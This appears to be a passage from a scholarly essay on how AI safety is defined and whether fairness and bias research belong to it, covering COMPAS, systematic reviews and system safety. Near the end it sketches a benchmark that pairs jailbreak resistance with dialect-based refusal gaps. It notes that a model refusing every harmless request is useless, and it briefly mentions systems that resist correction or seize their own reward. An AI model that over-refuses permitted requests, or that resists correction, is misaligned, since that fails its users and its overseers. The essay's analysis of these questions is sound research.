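A definition this broad may seem to admit everything critical that anyone writes about AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that much of the moral and political research on AI isn't about reducing harm. They give several examples:

- Some researchers ask who may legitimately hold power over others through AI systems.
- Some value transparency for its own sake, because people are owed an explanation of important decisions about them.
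- Research on algorithmic recourse helps people understand a decision that went against them, and possibly challenge it, without necessarily preventing the next bad decision.
- Work on accountability is mainly about justice for those whom a system has already harmed.
- Some projects try to make life better, for example through new forms of political representation.

This view would divide research on lending software. A study that measures whether the software wrongly rejects more women than men would count as AI safety, as would a method for correcting that disparity. A tool that tells a rejected woman which facts about her counted against her might not. An essay on whether a bank should be allowed to automate the decision would probably fall outside the field, though it and the first study may well be presented at the same ethics conference. Harding and Kirk-Giannini allow a project to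 belong to more than one discipline, so all of this research can still count as ethics.

This reply keeps the definition from being trivial, but the line it draws is unstable. Harding and Kirk-Giannini first name private concentration of power among the topics that clearly belong to AI safety, and later use questions of power as an example of what does not. They can reconcile the two by counting research on the damage that concentrated power does and excluding research on who has a right to it. That works only if being subject to illegitimate power is not itself a harm. Many political philosophers would say that it is, in which case research on who has a right to power would also count as safety. The definition does not say what a harm is, so a surveyor who adopts it has to decide what counts as one.

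The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which publishes statistics on AI research, needed a definition of AI safety research that a classifier could apply to every English-language AI article in its database. With CSET's analysts, it settled on research that helps AI systems do what they are meant to do in real use, with minimal adverse side effects. The definition covers undesired bias as well as robustness, explainability and alignment. It also includes work that implements a specific definition of fairness, but excludes theoretical and moral argument about what fairness is.

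Unless there is evidence to the contrary, ETO sensibly assumes that nobody intends a system to do what a reasonable outsider would condemn, such as illegally rejecting credit applicants because of their race. Discrimination therefore usually counts as a side effect, and a paper on it can qualify without having to establish what the lender intended.

In other respects ETO defines safety more narrowly than Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who count privacy harms and harm to the workers who process training data. ETO excludes most research on privacy-preserving machine learning, as well as the responsible production of training data except when it affects how the finished system behaves. Although both set out to define safety broadly, they would disagree about a good part of AI ethics.

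### The argument about what fairness is

Implementing fairness is hard to separate from arguing about it. Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2025) illustrates this with COMPAS, a program that more than 100 American jurisdictions have used to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica showed that it produced more false alarms for Black defendants than for white ones. Its makers replied that it was calibrated, meaning that its risk levels matched how often people went on to reoffend, and both claims can be true at once.

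Hendrycks describes three common measures of fairness. *Statistical parity* requires a program to give favourable decisions to each group at the same rate. *Equalised odds* requires the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate for each group. *Calibration* requires that predicted probabilities match what happens. No program can satisfy all three unless it predicts perfectly or the outcome it predicts is equally common in each group.

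For example, suppose a program rates 100 defendants from each of two groups, and that half of group A and a fifth of group B will reoffend. The program is calibrated, meaning that in both groups, 60 percent of those it rates high-risk reoffend, as do 10 percent of those it rates low-risk. If *h* is the share of a group rated high-risk, then 0.6*h* + 0.1(1 − *h*) must equal that group's overall reoffending rate. The program therefore rates 80 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B high-risk.

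| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high-risk | 80, of whom 48 reoffend | 20, of whom 12 reoffend |
| Rated low-risk | 20, of whom 2 reoffend | 80, of whom 8 reoffend |
| False positives among those who do not reoffend | 32 of 50 (64%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| False negatives among those who reoffend | 2 of 50 (4%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |

A harmless person in group A is more than six times as likely to be rated high-risk as a harmless person in group B, although the rating means the same thing in both groups. To equalise the false positives, the program would have to treat the groups differently, and the rating would no longer mean the same thing in both.

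An engineer asked to make this program safe has to know which of these rates is the harmful one. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that safety researchers mostly assume that a certain outcome is harmful and measurable, and then look for ways to prevent it. Research that disputes those assumptions often falls outside the field. A survey that left out such research would report methods for meeting each measure but omit the argument over which measure to meet. A reader choosing software for a court would need that argument at least as much as the methods.

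### Whether the word can bear the weight

Even if the definition leaves some things out, it may still be too broad to be useful. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) compare how people now use the term "AI safety" with a standard definition from older industries, in which a safe system poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They conclude that "safety" now also covers milder harms, such as damage to a user's emotional wellbeing, and new kinds of harm, including both systemic injustice and existential risk.

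By this account, neither side of the dispute can claim the original meaning. People who complain that including bias has diluted AI safety are often defending a meaning that was itself an extension of the term. Fearnley and Habli chose their baseline partly because it is clear and has legal standing, and they acknowledge that other definitions exist even within safety science. They decline to say whether the expansion is good or bad overall.

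Some writers object to counting every harm from AI as safety. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas said that its declaration had stretched safety to include "Pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine that the American agency responsible for physical safety at work also had to prevent workplace discrimination. His comparison is a good argument about regulators, who have limited staff and need a clear remit. It has less force against a survey, which would only have to describe research on discrimination, not prevent discrimination.

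A more serious problem for surveyors is that calling several goals "safety" can hide conflicts between them. Hendrycks reports that enforcing fairness constraints often makes a model less accurate, though researchers have sometimes improved both. If fairness and accuracy both count as safety, a model described as safer might have improved on one and declined on the other. Fearnley and Habli cite a related warning that merging safety with other good properties lets companies present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini fear the same kind of misuse from a narrow definition, so a dishonest company could apparently exploit a broad definition or a narrow one.

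The remedy in both cases is to name the harm. Fearnley and Habli think a broad meaning of safety might even encourage this. In industries such as nuclear power, a developer writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. If "harm" can mean bias, injury or extinction, the developer has to state which ones the argument covers. A survey can do the same by reporting separately on each harm it includes.

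### Where broad surveys put fairness

Surveys that include fairness vary in how much they cover it. Ji, Qiu and colleagues organise their long survey *AI Alignment* (2023) around four objectives for an aligned system: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. Under ethicality, they say that a system should not show bias against particular groups, and they cite *Gender Shades*, the best-known study in fairness research. They therefore count the bias documented in that study as a failure of alignment.

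They give fairness as a value only one paragraph, between machine ethics and cross-cultural values, in a passage on topics at the boundary of alignment but well within AI safety. They write that fairness has a relatively clear definition compared with other human values. They define it as the absence of prejudice or favouritism based on a person's characteristics, and list methods for reducing bias before, during and after training. They mention that the definition is controversial but do not explain the conflict between fairness measures that Hendrycks describes, which is the main reason to doubt that the definition is relatively clear.

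Ji and colleagues also mark which objectives each line of research serves. For example, they list ethicality as a main objective of red-teaming and of training on human feedback. But their definition of ethicality also covers harm to individuals and respect for diverse preferences, so a reader can't tell from the mark whether a method is relevant to bias. Their framework includes fairness but connects little of the research to it.

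Hendrycks goes into far more detail, with about eleven pages on where bias comes from, how to measure it and how to reduce it. He puts them in the part of the book called "Ethics and Society", which comes after the part called "Safety". He explains in the introduction that the earlier part is about making individual systems safe, and the later part is about what people should then direct them to do. That division suits a dispute over what a court should value, but it suits his other examples less well. For example, Amazon trained a program on its past hiring decisions, and the program marked down applicants from women's colleges. Hendrycks uses this case to show that bias can arise against the developers' intentions, which would make it an accident in the sense of *Concrete Problems*.

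The introduction also lists bias among the subjects of the chapter on the safety of single systems, although none of that chapter's headings mentions it. Yet the fairness pages draw on the safety chapters repeatedly. Hendrycks warns that developers can satisfy a narrow measure of fairness without being fair, and refers readers to his account of proxy gaming, in which a system pursues a measurable stand-in for the real goal. He also refers them to his chapter on complex systems when he discusses how biased decisions become data for later models. Readers of those pages will learn to analyse discrimination with the same concepts as other failures, so the textbook integrates the subjects better than its table of contents suggests.

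The survey that treats bias and other safety topics most equally covers only language models. *Large Language Model Safety* (Shi, Shen and colleagues, 2024) defines safety as responsible development, deployment and use that avoids intended or unintended harm, and its first example of harmful output is biased output. It divides the field into value misalignment, robustness to attack, misuse and autonomous AI risks. Social bias is the first topic under value misalignment, with its own sections on definition, causes, remedies, evaluation and future work. It gets about seven pages, roughly as many as the whole chapter on autonomous AI, which covers deception and instrumental goals. The chapter on interpretability also lists bias among the problems that looking inside a model might help to solve.

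A survey can give a topic equal space and still not draw on the research community that knows it best. Shi and colleagues name twelve conferences as their main sources, all on AI, language processing, data mining or information retrieval. FAccT and AIES are not among them. They also searched with general terms such as "AI Safety" and "AI Risks", and added targeted keywords for particular topics. This is a reasonable way to find methods for measuring and removing bias in language models, but it is less likely to find research on who should decide what counts as bias, or on what happens to people after a biased decision.

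A broad definition of AI safety also doesn't determine how much space a survey gives to fairness. D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, survey approaches to AI safety for philosophers and define the field as work to mitigate the harms AI systems cause. The research directions they select include instilling ethical principles in AI systems, supervising systems more capable than people, interpretability, and corrigibility (roughly, a system's willingness to accept correction). All four are familiar from alignment research, though the first could include work on bias. They chose directions to which philosophers have contributed or could contribute most, so the survey's emphasis reflects its intended readers, even though a defender of the all-harms definition co-wrote it.

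## The engineering view and the review of 383 papers

Under the engineering definition, AI safety is the newest branch of a discipline that already deals with aircraft, medicines and nuclear power. The main empirical support for this definition is *AI Safety for Everyone*, a systematic review that Balint Gyevnar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. They asked which risks AI safety research addresses and what remedies it proposes. They thought public debate had narrowed the field to preventing extinction, and they wanted to compare that picture with the published research.

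### How Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh chose the papers

They searched Web of Science and Scopus, two databases that index peer-reviewed work from many disciplines, and finished searching on 1 November 2023. To be found, a paper had to match three lists of words in its title, abstract or author keywords:

- a term for the technology, such as "artificial intelligence", "AGI", "machine learning" or "reinforcement learning";
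- a word that starts with "safe", "robust" or "align";
- a word connected with some stage of a system's life, such as "design", "model", "data", "train", "online" or "delete".

Nearly every machine learning abstract contains "model" or "data", so the life-cycle words exclude very few papers. The selection depends mostly on "safe", "robust" and "align".

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also used snowball sampling, which follows citations from papers already known to be relevant, to catch influential work that the databases miss. They started from 11 papers, none of which is a study of discrimination. The 11 include *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a proposal to make AI systems safer by having them debate each other, two papers on inferring a person's goals from behaviour, and a survey of machine unlearning (making a trained model forget some of its data).

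The database search found 2,666 papers, and snowballing found 117. The reviewers screened titles and abstracts, then read the full texts. They dropped a paper if it was not mainly about AI, if its stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI algorithms, or if its contribution was too specific to one application to generalize. That left 383, so the reviewers' judgement removed about six in seven papers. Another team could repeat the search exactly but might decide many of those exclusions differently.

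Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh then gave each paper extra keywords and used these to sort the papers by risk and by method. They acknowledge that this introduces some bias, but think the effect is minimal because there are so many papers. A large number of papers evens out random errors but not consistent ones, such as always filing discrimination under some other heading.

### What the papers are about

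A map of the terms that occur together in titles and abstracts shows four clusters. The largest concerns people and society, and includes terms related to trust, accountability, health and safety assurance. Another covers safe reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error without breaking set limits. A third covers supervised learning, mostly classifiers that can handle noisy data, and the last covers attacks on neural networks and defences against them.

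The reviewers also sorted the papers into eight types of risk, building on a scheme from DeepMind. In order from the most common to the least:

| Type of risk | What the papers deal with |
|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | Wrong labels, odd data points, corrupted inputs |
| Lack of monitoring | Models nobody can see into; breaches of privacy or of ethical principles |
| System misspecification | Wrong requirements or modelling choices; models that are slow to update |
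| Lack of control enforcement | Systems whose goals differ from what people want |
| Unsafe exploration | Harm done while a system learns by trial and error |
| Adversarial attacks | Inputs or training data that someone has tampered with |
| Non-stationary distributions | Conditions that change after training |
| Undesirable behaviour | Systems that rewrite themselves, seize their own reward or resist correction |

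The few papers that discuss existential risk directly are in the last and smallest group. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (2025), an essay on the review, Kasirzadeh writes that a very small fraction of the papers are concerned with extinction. She adds that roughly two-thirds propose or test a concrete remedy.

### From the papers to a definition

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety extends ordinary technological safety, and they name an older counterpart for each cluster. Aviation and medicine also aim to protect users and the public. Safe reinforcement learning uses control theory, which engineers have long applied to complex machines. Work on noisy data resembles reliability engineering, and work on attacks resembles computer security.

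They give three reasons for not defining the field by existential risk. That framing may exclude researchers who care about safety but approach it differently. It could lead the public to think that AI safety is only about extreme scenarios. And people who doubt the forecasts of catastrophe may come to resist safety measures in general. At least one writer fears the opposite, that a broad meaning makes safety easier to dismiss as politics. A review of papers can't test these claims about how people react to a label, but surveys of researchers, voters and legislators could.

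Kasirzadeh expects the engineering view to improve regulation as well. Lawmakers could target failures they can observe, companies would have measurable standards to meet, and people who disagree about the odds of extinction could still agree that self-driving cars should obey speed limits. Discrimination would be harder to regulate this way than speeding, because in a case like COMPAS, regulators would have to choose between rival measures of fairness before they could enforce any.

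She also names three design principles that the older safety fields share, and two of them apply well to a biased hiring program. The employer can continuously monitor error rates for men and women separately, and technical standards can be paired with rules that change as evidence accumulates. The third principle, redundancy, helps much less, because a backup program trained on the same past decisions will probably reject the same women.

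### Two papers and one search

How far the review supports including fairness depends on whether its method could have found fairness papers. "A robust approach to model-based classification based on trimming and constraints", a paper on noisy labels, shows how the search works. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh cite it in their largest risk group, and its subtitle mentions semi-supervised learning and label noise.

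The other is an invented abstract in the usual style of fairness research. It reads: "We study a machine learning model that a company trained on ten years of its own hiring data. The model ranks women below men with the same qualifications. We propose a correction that closes most of the gap with little loss of accuracy."

| Search condition | Noisy-label paper (title only) | Hiring-bias paper (invented abstract) |
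|---|---|---|
| A term for the technology | "semi-supervised learning" | "machine learning" |
| "Safe", "robust" or "align" | "robust" | none |
| A life-cycle word | "model-based" | "model", "trained", "data" |
| Outcome | found | missed |

The search missed the hiring paper only because of its vocabulary. If the paper had included the phrase "a robust correction", the search would have found it, and the reviewers would then have applied their three criteria.

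The paper is plainly about AI. It might look too specific to hiring, but the reviewers kept a study of phishing-email detectors, so a narrow application did not always rule a paper out. It is doubtful whether the paper meets the criterion on motivation, since its aim is fair treatment for women. A reviewer who counts every harm from AI as a safety matter would see a clear need for safe AI there, and a reviewer with a narrower definition would not. The outcome therefore depends on the same question that a survey writer might cite the review to settle.

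Both papers may describe the same defect. If managers used to mark qualified women as unsuitable, the company's data contains more wrong labels for women than for men. A statistician could call this label noise, and a fairness researcher would call it discrimination. The choice of term also matters for the remedy. A method that discards unusual data points may protect a classifier from errors, but if few women applied, it could also discard some of the women's records.

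The search did find some fairness research. One of the reviews that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh cite examines trade-offs between accuracy, robustness, fairness and privacy, and has "robustness" in its title. Another paper they cite, on a tool called FairRover for building fair models, has none of the three key stems in its title, so the search must have matched its abstract or keywords, or the reviewers must have found it through snowballing. But the review has no risk type for discrimination, so readers can't tell how many fairness papers it included or which types the reviewers assigned them to. In their discussion, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh list bias among the concerns they found, alongside misspecification, poor robustness and inadequate monitoring. They explain how each of the other concerns leads to harm, but not how bias does.

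### What the count can support

The finding about extinction is much better supported. A paper on the risk of extinction from AI will probably mention "safety" or "alignment", and the search also covered "AGI" and artificial superintelligence, so it had a good chance of finding such papers. The main weakness is that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh looked mostly at peer-reviewed work, as they acknowledge, while much of the writing on catastrophic risk appears on forums and as preprints.

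The count also reflects what the papers are about more than why people wrote them. For example, the review lists Christiano's work on training systems from human preferences among its methods for safer learning. His main concern is catastrophe, but someone who read only that entry would take the work for ordinary engineering. The papers on goals that differ from human preferences, a mid-sized group in the table, could include many more by researchers who worry about catastrophe but do not discuss it in print. So the review shows that few of these papers are about extinction, but it does not show how many people wrote them because they were worried about it.

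The review is also limited by its date. Silva and Oduro found that more than half of the safety papers they counted from 2020 to 2025 appeared in 2025, well after Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh stopped searching.

The noise-and-outliers group is large partly because the search included "robust", the standard word in statistics for methods that withstand outliers and bad data. That search term may also partly explain why AI safety resembles reliability engineering in the review. Searching for "fair", "bias" and "discriminate" instead would have made the field look more like social policy.

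Adding those words to the list would be easy. "Bias" has other technical meanings in machine learning, so it would bring in many irrelevant papers. "Align" does too, because researchers also align images and genetic sequences, and the reviewers already discard most of what they find, so they could filter out the extra papers. But finding more fairness papers this way would not prove that they belong to AI safety, because the result would follow from the reviewers' choice of search words. Comparing the two literatures would be a better test, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh did this in a larger study in 2026.

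*AI Safety for Everyone* is therefore good evidence that most of the peer-reviewed literature up to 2023 was not about extinction, but poor evidence that fairness belongs to AI safety. System safety specialists in the engineering tradition do argue for including discrimination, but their argument doesn't rely on counting papers.

### Reliability is not safety

System safety is the branch of safety engineering that deals with complex systems run partly by software. Nancy Leveson, one of its pioneers, describes it as managing hazards, from identifying them to eliminating or controlling them. Roel Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies her lessons to AI, beginning with the claim that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.

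Reliability is a property of a component, such as a classifier that keeps giving the right answer, while safety is a property of the whole system, which includes the people who use the classifier, the rules they work under and the people they make decisions about. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) gives an example for each half of Leveson's claim. A malicious user can rely on an extremely accurate face recognition program to single out members of a persecuted group. Flying remains safe even if a weather model is often wrong, because pilots get live measurements and train for sudden changes.

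This complicates the argument of *AI Safety for Everyone*. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh cite Leveson and Dobbe as part of the tradition they want the field to join, but they compare one of their clusters to reliability engineering and count it as evidence of continuity with that tradition. By Leveson's standard, a classifier that withstands noisy labels is more reliable, but whether it makes anyone safer depends on how people use it. Much of the research in the largest risk group would then be useful work on components that isn't yet safety research.

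Dobbe made his 2025 argument in a response to the *International AI Safety Report*, which lists bias, along with unreliability and loss of control, as a malfunction that can cause unintended harm. Dobbe accepts that these are risks but dislikes the word "unintended", because a developer who knows about a malfunction can foresee the harm. The errors in *Gender Shades* may have been unexpected in 2017, which would make them accidents as *Concrete Problems* uses the term. After Buolamwini and Gebru published the error rates, a company that kept selling the same program could hardly call further errors unexpected. Those errors would no longer count as accidents, but system safety would still treat them as hazards.

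### Discrimination as a hazard of the whole system

Leveson defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss under the worst surrounding conditions. Designers should draw the system's boundary to include the conditions they have some control over. Dobbe applies these ideas to software that predicts where crimes will happen.

Suppose engineers test the software's model for bias and correct it. The police still use discretion, and they make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already patrol heavily. When the engineers retrain the model on those arrests, it becomes biased again, although nobody made a mathematical mistake. Engineers who analyse only the model see a series of successful corrections. If they also include the police and the source of the data in their analysis, they can identify discrimination as a hazard before anyone installs the software.

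Dobbe's other main example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. An algorithm that classified people by risk discriminated by ethnicity and income. Families went deep into debt and lost their homes, couples divorced, and some people killed themselves. Dobbe analyses the case with a standard tool of system safety, which lists four things that any controller needs, whether it is a person or a program:

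- **A goal**, including the limits it must keep to. Nothing in the system ruled out condemning an innocent family.
- **Means of action.** The system had these, since its classifications informed decisions about families.
- **Observation** of the process it controls. The inputs were illegitimate, so the authorities were acting on information that could not justify an accusation.
- **A model** of that process. The model left out what a false accusation would do to a family's money and health.

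Dobbe argues that if designers had included the effects of a false accusation, they would have seen the need for constraints, including a proper way for families to contest the verdict. The engineering view is wider than the all-harms definition here, because Dobbe counts the right to challenge a decision among the system's safeguards, while Harding and Kirk-Giannini leave most research on challenging decisions outside safety. When an appeal succeeds, the authority also learns that it made a mistake and can protect the next family as well.

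Dobbe was writing while investigations into the scandal continued, and he explains it in hindsight. He says that designers would naturally have identified the hazards if they had modelled the human consequences, but he does not report a case in which a team did this in advance and avoided discriminating. The analysis shows that system safety can describe discrimination, but not how often it would prevent it.

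The Dutch case would count as a safety failure even by the older industrial standard that Fearnley and Habli use, since people lost property and some died. A classifier that labels a woman as a man doesn't by itself cause either kind of loss. A strict engineer could therefore include research on some kinds of discrimination and exclude the rest, depending on the consequences. No survey discussed so far has tried to divide the fairness literature this way.

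It is also unclear whether Dobbe himself counts fairness as part of safety. In 2022 he treated discrimination as a hazard, but in his 2025 response he wrote that the methods of system safety have value beyond safety, and listed fairness, justice, access, privacy and security among the other public values they have served. On that wording, fairness and safety are separate goals that share a method. A survey of methods would then have good reason to cover both, but a survey defined by the goal of safety might not.

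### Where failures start

The evidence that accidents have social causes is stronger than the evidence on discrimination. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe looked for real failures that matched three of the problems Amodei and colleagues had illustrated with an imaginary cleaning robot.

One was the death of a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test car hit her. The software had failed to identify her as a pedestrian while she was crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber expected the software to fail sometimes, so it had put a driver in the car, but the driver was looking at a phone. Managers could check on their drivers afterwards but rarely did. The federal investigators blamed the company's inadequate safety culture. A survey that listed only methods for detecting pedestrians would have missed that culture, the part of the system the investigators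 most wanted to change.

Raji and Dobbe's account of side effects comes close to the concerns of AI ethics, though their paper does not discuss discrimination as such. Amodei and colleagues wrote about harm that a system does while it carries out its task. Raji and Dobbe add the harm that people do to build it, such as underpaying the workers who label disturbing images, or collecting millions of faces for training without regard to privacy. They also point out that the company expects some side effects and may profit from them at the expense of people with less power. They want those people to have a say in the safety requirements.

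Lazar and Nelson made the same case more generally in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), written before the first AI Safety Summit. They argued that the prevailing technical agenda was inadequate and that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the dangers of advanced AI, present or future. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh say that researchers still have to work out what sociotechnical safety would mean for the field as a whole, and cite a 2023 paper by Weidinger and colleagues on evaluating generative AI as a start.

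### The Lloyd's Register Foundation review

A more recent overview shows how much a survey's contents can change when its authors start from the whole system. In *The AI Safety Paradox*, Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues (2026) reviewed 333 sources on the safe adoption of AI in engineered systems. The report is part of a series from the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity that supports research on engineering safety at sea, on land and in the air. They decline to redefine safety, which they call a disputed concept, and look at critical infrastructure, the safety of workers, and the environment.

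Their list of general risks from advanced AI starts with biased and faulty data, ahead of false statements by language models, loss of control and cyberattacks. By "bias" they mostly mean unrepresentative training data, for instance because so much of it is in English, and they worry that critical systems will be built on poor foundations. This is close to the reliability problems in *AI Safety for Everyone*. Their case study of financial services covers discrimination, citing a review by the British financial regulator that found several sources of bias in machine learning, leading to unfair outcomes for vulnerable groups.

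In *An End-to-End View of AI Safety*, a summary of the findings, Coldicutt goes further and concludes that nobody can meaningfully assess how safe AI is without asking who bears the harm. She names people subject to biased decisions in finance, welfare and justice among those who bear most of it.

The review is weaker evidence about the field than its 333 sources might suggest. Coldicutt and colleagues limited their search to 20 days, chose their three areas beforehand, and used news stories and newsletters along with academic papers. They therefore can't estimate what share of safety research deals with bias, and they don't try to. The review does show that an organisation devoted to traditional engineering safety was willing to publish an account of AI safety that includes discrimination, the working conditions of data labellers and the water used by data centres.

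Both reviews place themselves in the engineering tradition, but one has no category for discrimination while the other treats it as a recurring problem. They differ because the two teams drew the boundary of the system in different places. A survey of models will mostly find reliability problems. Leaving out discrimination would be hard to justify in a survey that also covers the people and institutions around the models.

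### Philosophy and governance

Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that the engineering definition leaves out theoretical work. Their objection would also apply to work on liability law or international agreements, which doesn't use engineering methods either. If the objection succeeds, the engineering definition is too narrow to cover much of the research on catastrophic risk and a good part of AI ethics.

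Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh can answer that they included such work. They counted governance recommendations among the remedies they looked for. Their 383 papers include purely philosophical ones, on subjects such as aligning AI with human values, the theorised risks of AGI, and whether an AI could be a legal person. Others use mathematics to study how a perfectly rational agent would behave. But the definition they draw from these papers is narrower than the papers themselves. When they argue that AI safety grew out of older safety research, they point to algorithms, simulations, testing and tools for inspecting models. They name no counterpart in aviation or medicine for a paper on legal personhood.

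System safety provides a better answer for governance. Dobbe quotes Leveson's list of what the discipline covers, which includes political and social processes, the interests of managers, the effect of the law on accident investigations, the licensing of critical staff and public sentiment. Engineers in this tradition call the institutions that keep a system within its limits a "safety control structure", and they regard designing it as part of their work. On this view, research on regulators, audits and courts belongs to safety engineering whenever it concerns controlling a hazard.

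Philosophy is harder to fit into the engineering view. An engineer needs to know what counts as a loss before looking for hazards, and people may disagree about that, as they did over COMPAS. Raji and Dobbe would have the affected people deliberate about it. That gives them a procedure for reaching a decision, but they would still need arguments to consider. Engineers can use those arguments in their work, but they have no particular skill at judging them.

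Theoretical work on whether intelligent agents would seek power partly fits the engineering view, since safety engineers also look for hazards before they build anything. However, Kasirzadeh bases much of her case on how older fields improved. Early aircraft inspections became today's strict rules through decades of learning from failures, and she expects AI standards to develop similarly, although she grants that AI presents fundamentally different challenges. Researchers turn to theory mainly because they fear a first failure that would leave no chance to learn, so the history of aviation is less useful to them.

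A defender of the engineering view can widen it to include regulators, philosophers and affected communities, but each addition makes it harder to distinguish from the all-harms definition. Only its way of organising the material remains distinctive. A survey organised this way would start from a particular loss, such as a family wrongly accused of fraud, and trace which parts of the system could have prevented it. It would describe the training data, the model, the official and the appeals court together, regardless of which conference published the research on each.

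## One field, two linked fields or two separate fields

AI safety and AI ethics researchers disagree about how closely they should work together, though some problems need research from both groups, such as tracing a false accusation of fraud from the training data to the appeals court. Some want a single field with shared tests and conferences. Others prefer bridging, in which two fields cooperate on particular problems and otherwise work separately. Some people in each group want the fields to stay separate. A survey writer therefore has to decide whether to combine the two literatures, link them, or leave one to other surveys.

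### The case for one field

Roytburg and Miller argue that AI safety and AI ethics should merge. They reason that companies earn more by making their systems capable than by making them cautious, which puts researchers who want harmless systems at a disadvantage. This may give the two communities a reason to work together, but most of these researchers' collaborations stay within one community.

Roytburg and Miller also think that the two communities need each other's ideas. They write that safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control and ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice, but that a safe system has to be just and a just system has to be controllable. It is easy to accept that a just system has to be controllable, since a benefits program with fair rules will not stay fair if anyone can trick it into ignoring them. Whether a safe system has to be just depends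 on what counts as safe. An aligned lending program can still discriminate, and only someone who already counts discrimination as a safety failure would call it unsafe. This part of the argument relies on the all-harms definition, so it can't be used to support that definition.

They add that each community gives governments an incomplete picture. In their view, the *International AI Safety Report* concentrates on technical control and existential risk and largely neglects bias, while UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI gives solid guidance on fairness but offers fewer technical solutions and does not deal with long-term catastrophe. Their criticism of the safety report probably goes too far, since the report lists bias among the malfunctions that cause harm. Still, an official who read only one of the two documents could easily get a one-sided account.

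Roytburg and Miller propose bringing the fields together through shared benchmarks, shared venues and combined methods. The venues would include conference tracks, workshops and doctoral meetings that require technical and social scientists to write papers together, with reviewers from both fields. The mixed reviewing probably matters more than the co-authorship rule, which people could satisfy by adding a colleague's name. Without mixed reviewing, a paper that spans both fields may go to reviewers who see the value of only half of it.

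Combining methods would mean using each community's tools on the other's problems. Interpretability research could help auditors see how a hiring model represents women. Participatory design, in which the people a system affects help to design it, could help safety researchers learn which human values their oversight should protect. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's 2026 comparison of the two literatures, found that ethics researchers already use autoencoders, a common tool in interpretability research, to study bias inside models, but safety researchers almost never use participatory methods.

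Andrus and colleagues would start with graduate training, in which students would work on real problems in the public interest while they learn technical skills. They would also include a third group, who study robots and other automated machines that work around people. In their account, AI safety researchers worry mainly about extinction, fair machine learning researchers about inequality, and this third group about accidents. The third group's work on automated cars is obviously connected to safety, so anyone who wants to unite the first two fields needs a reason to leave out the third.

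A survey of a unified field would cover bias throughout its chapters instead of in a separate one. The chapter on interpretability would include tools for finding hidden triggers and tools for finding stereotypes, and the chapter on oversight would discuss who gets to set the standard. The author would have to search FAccT and AIES as well as the machine learning conferences, and would probably need co-authors from both communities to judge the papers found.

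### A joint test of jailbreaks and fairness

A benchmark is a standard test that lets people compare models. Roytburg and Miller suggest one that would require a model to resist jailbreaks and satisfy group fairness constraints at the same time. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Roytburg and Miller leave the details open, but the test could work like this:

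1. Testers send the model 1,000 harmful requests, disguised with known jailbreak methods, and count how many it answers.
2. They send it 1,000 harmless requests in standard American English and the same 1,000 in African American English, and count the refusals in each dialect.
3. They subtract the smaller refusal rate from the larger one to get the fairness gap.

The two tests belong together because making a model refuse more often is an easy way to stop jailbreaks. If the extra refusals fall mainly on speakers of one dialect, a jailbreak test on its own will show only an improvement.

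Suppose the testers want a single score, and average the percentage of jailbreaks that the model resists with 100 minus the fairness gap. Three imaginary models might do as follows:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks that succeed | 2% | 20% | 0% |
| Harmless requests refused, standard American English | 4% | 3% | 100% |
| Harmless requests refused, African American English | 24% | 5% | 100% |
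| Fairness gap (percentage points) | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| Single score | 89 | 89 | 100 |

Models A and B get the same score. Model A stops nearly all the attacks but is six times as likely to refuse a harmless request if it is written in African American English. Model B treats the dialects almost equally but fails to stop a fifth of the attacks. Neither a welfare office nor a laboratory worried about recipes for pathogens should use that score to choose between them. Model C scores highest because it refuses every request, which stops all the attacks and treats the dialects equally but makes the model useless.

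Roytburg and Miller describe requirements that a model must meet, which would work better than an average. The testers could require that at most 5 percent of jailbreaks succeed and that the gap be at most 5 points. Model A would then fail on fairness and Model B on jailbreaks. Model C would still pass, so the testers would also need a limit on refusals of harmless requests.

Someone who worries about pathogens will set those limits differently from someone who worries about unequal service. The testers must also decide what fairness means, because a model could refuse both groups equally often and still give one of them worse answers. Roytburg and Miller want a benchmark that forces researchers to confront such trade-offs, and this one would. It wouldn't settle them, so a survey that reports the results should give each figure separately.

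### Earlier proposals for linking the fields

Proposals to reconcile the two sides predate the 2023 quarrel, and the main ones do not propose merging them. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, described "presentist" and "futurist" factions and hoped to reconcile them through their shared interest in AI. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called the divide a mistake.

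Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh gave each side a practical reason to read the other's work. People who worry about the distant future should take an interest in today's policies and research directions, because these could affect how things turn out later. People who work on current harms could use the other side's forecasts and contingency planning. These are good reasons for a survey to cite both literatures, but they don't require anyone to change fields.

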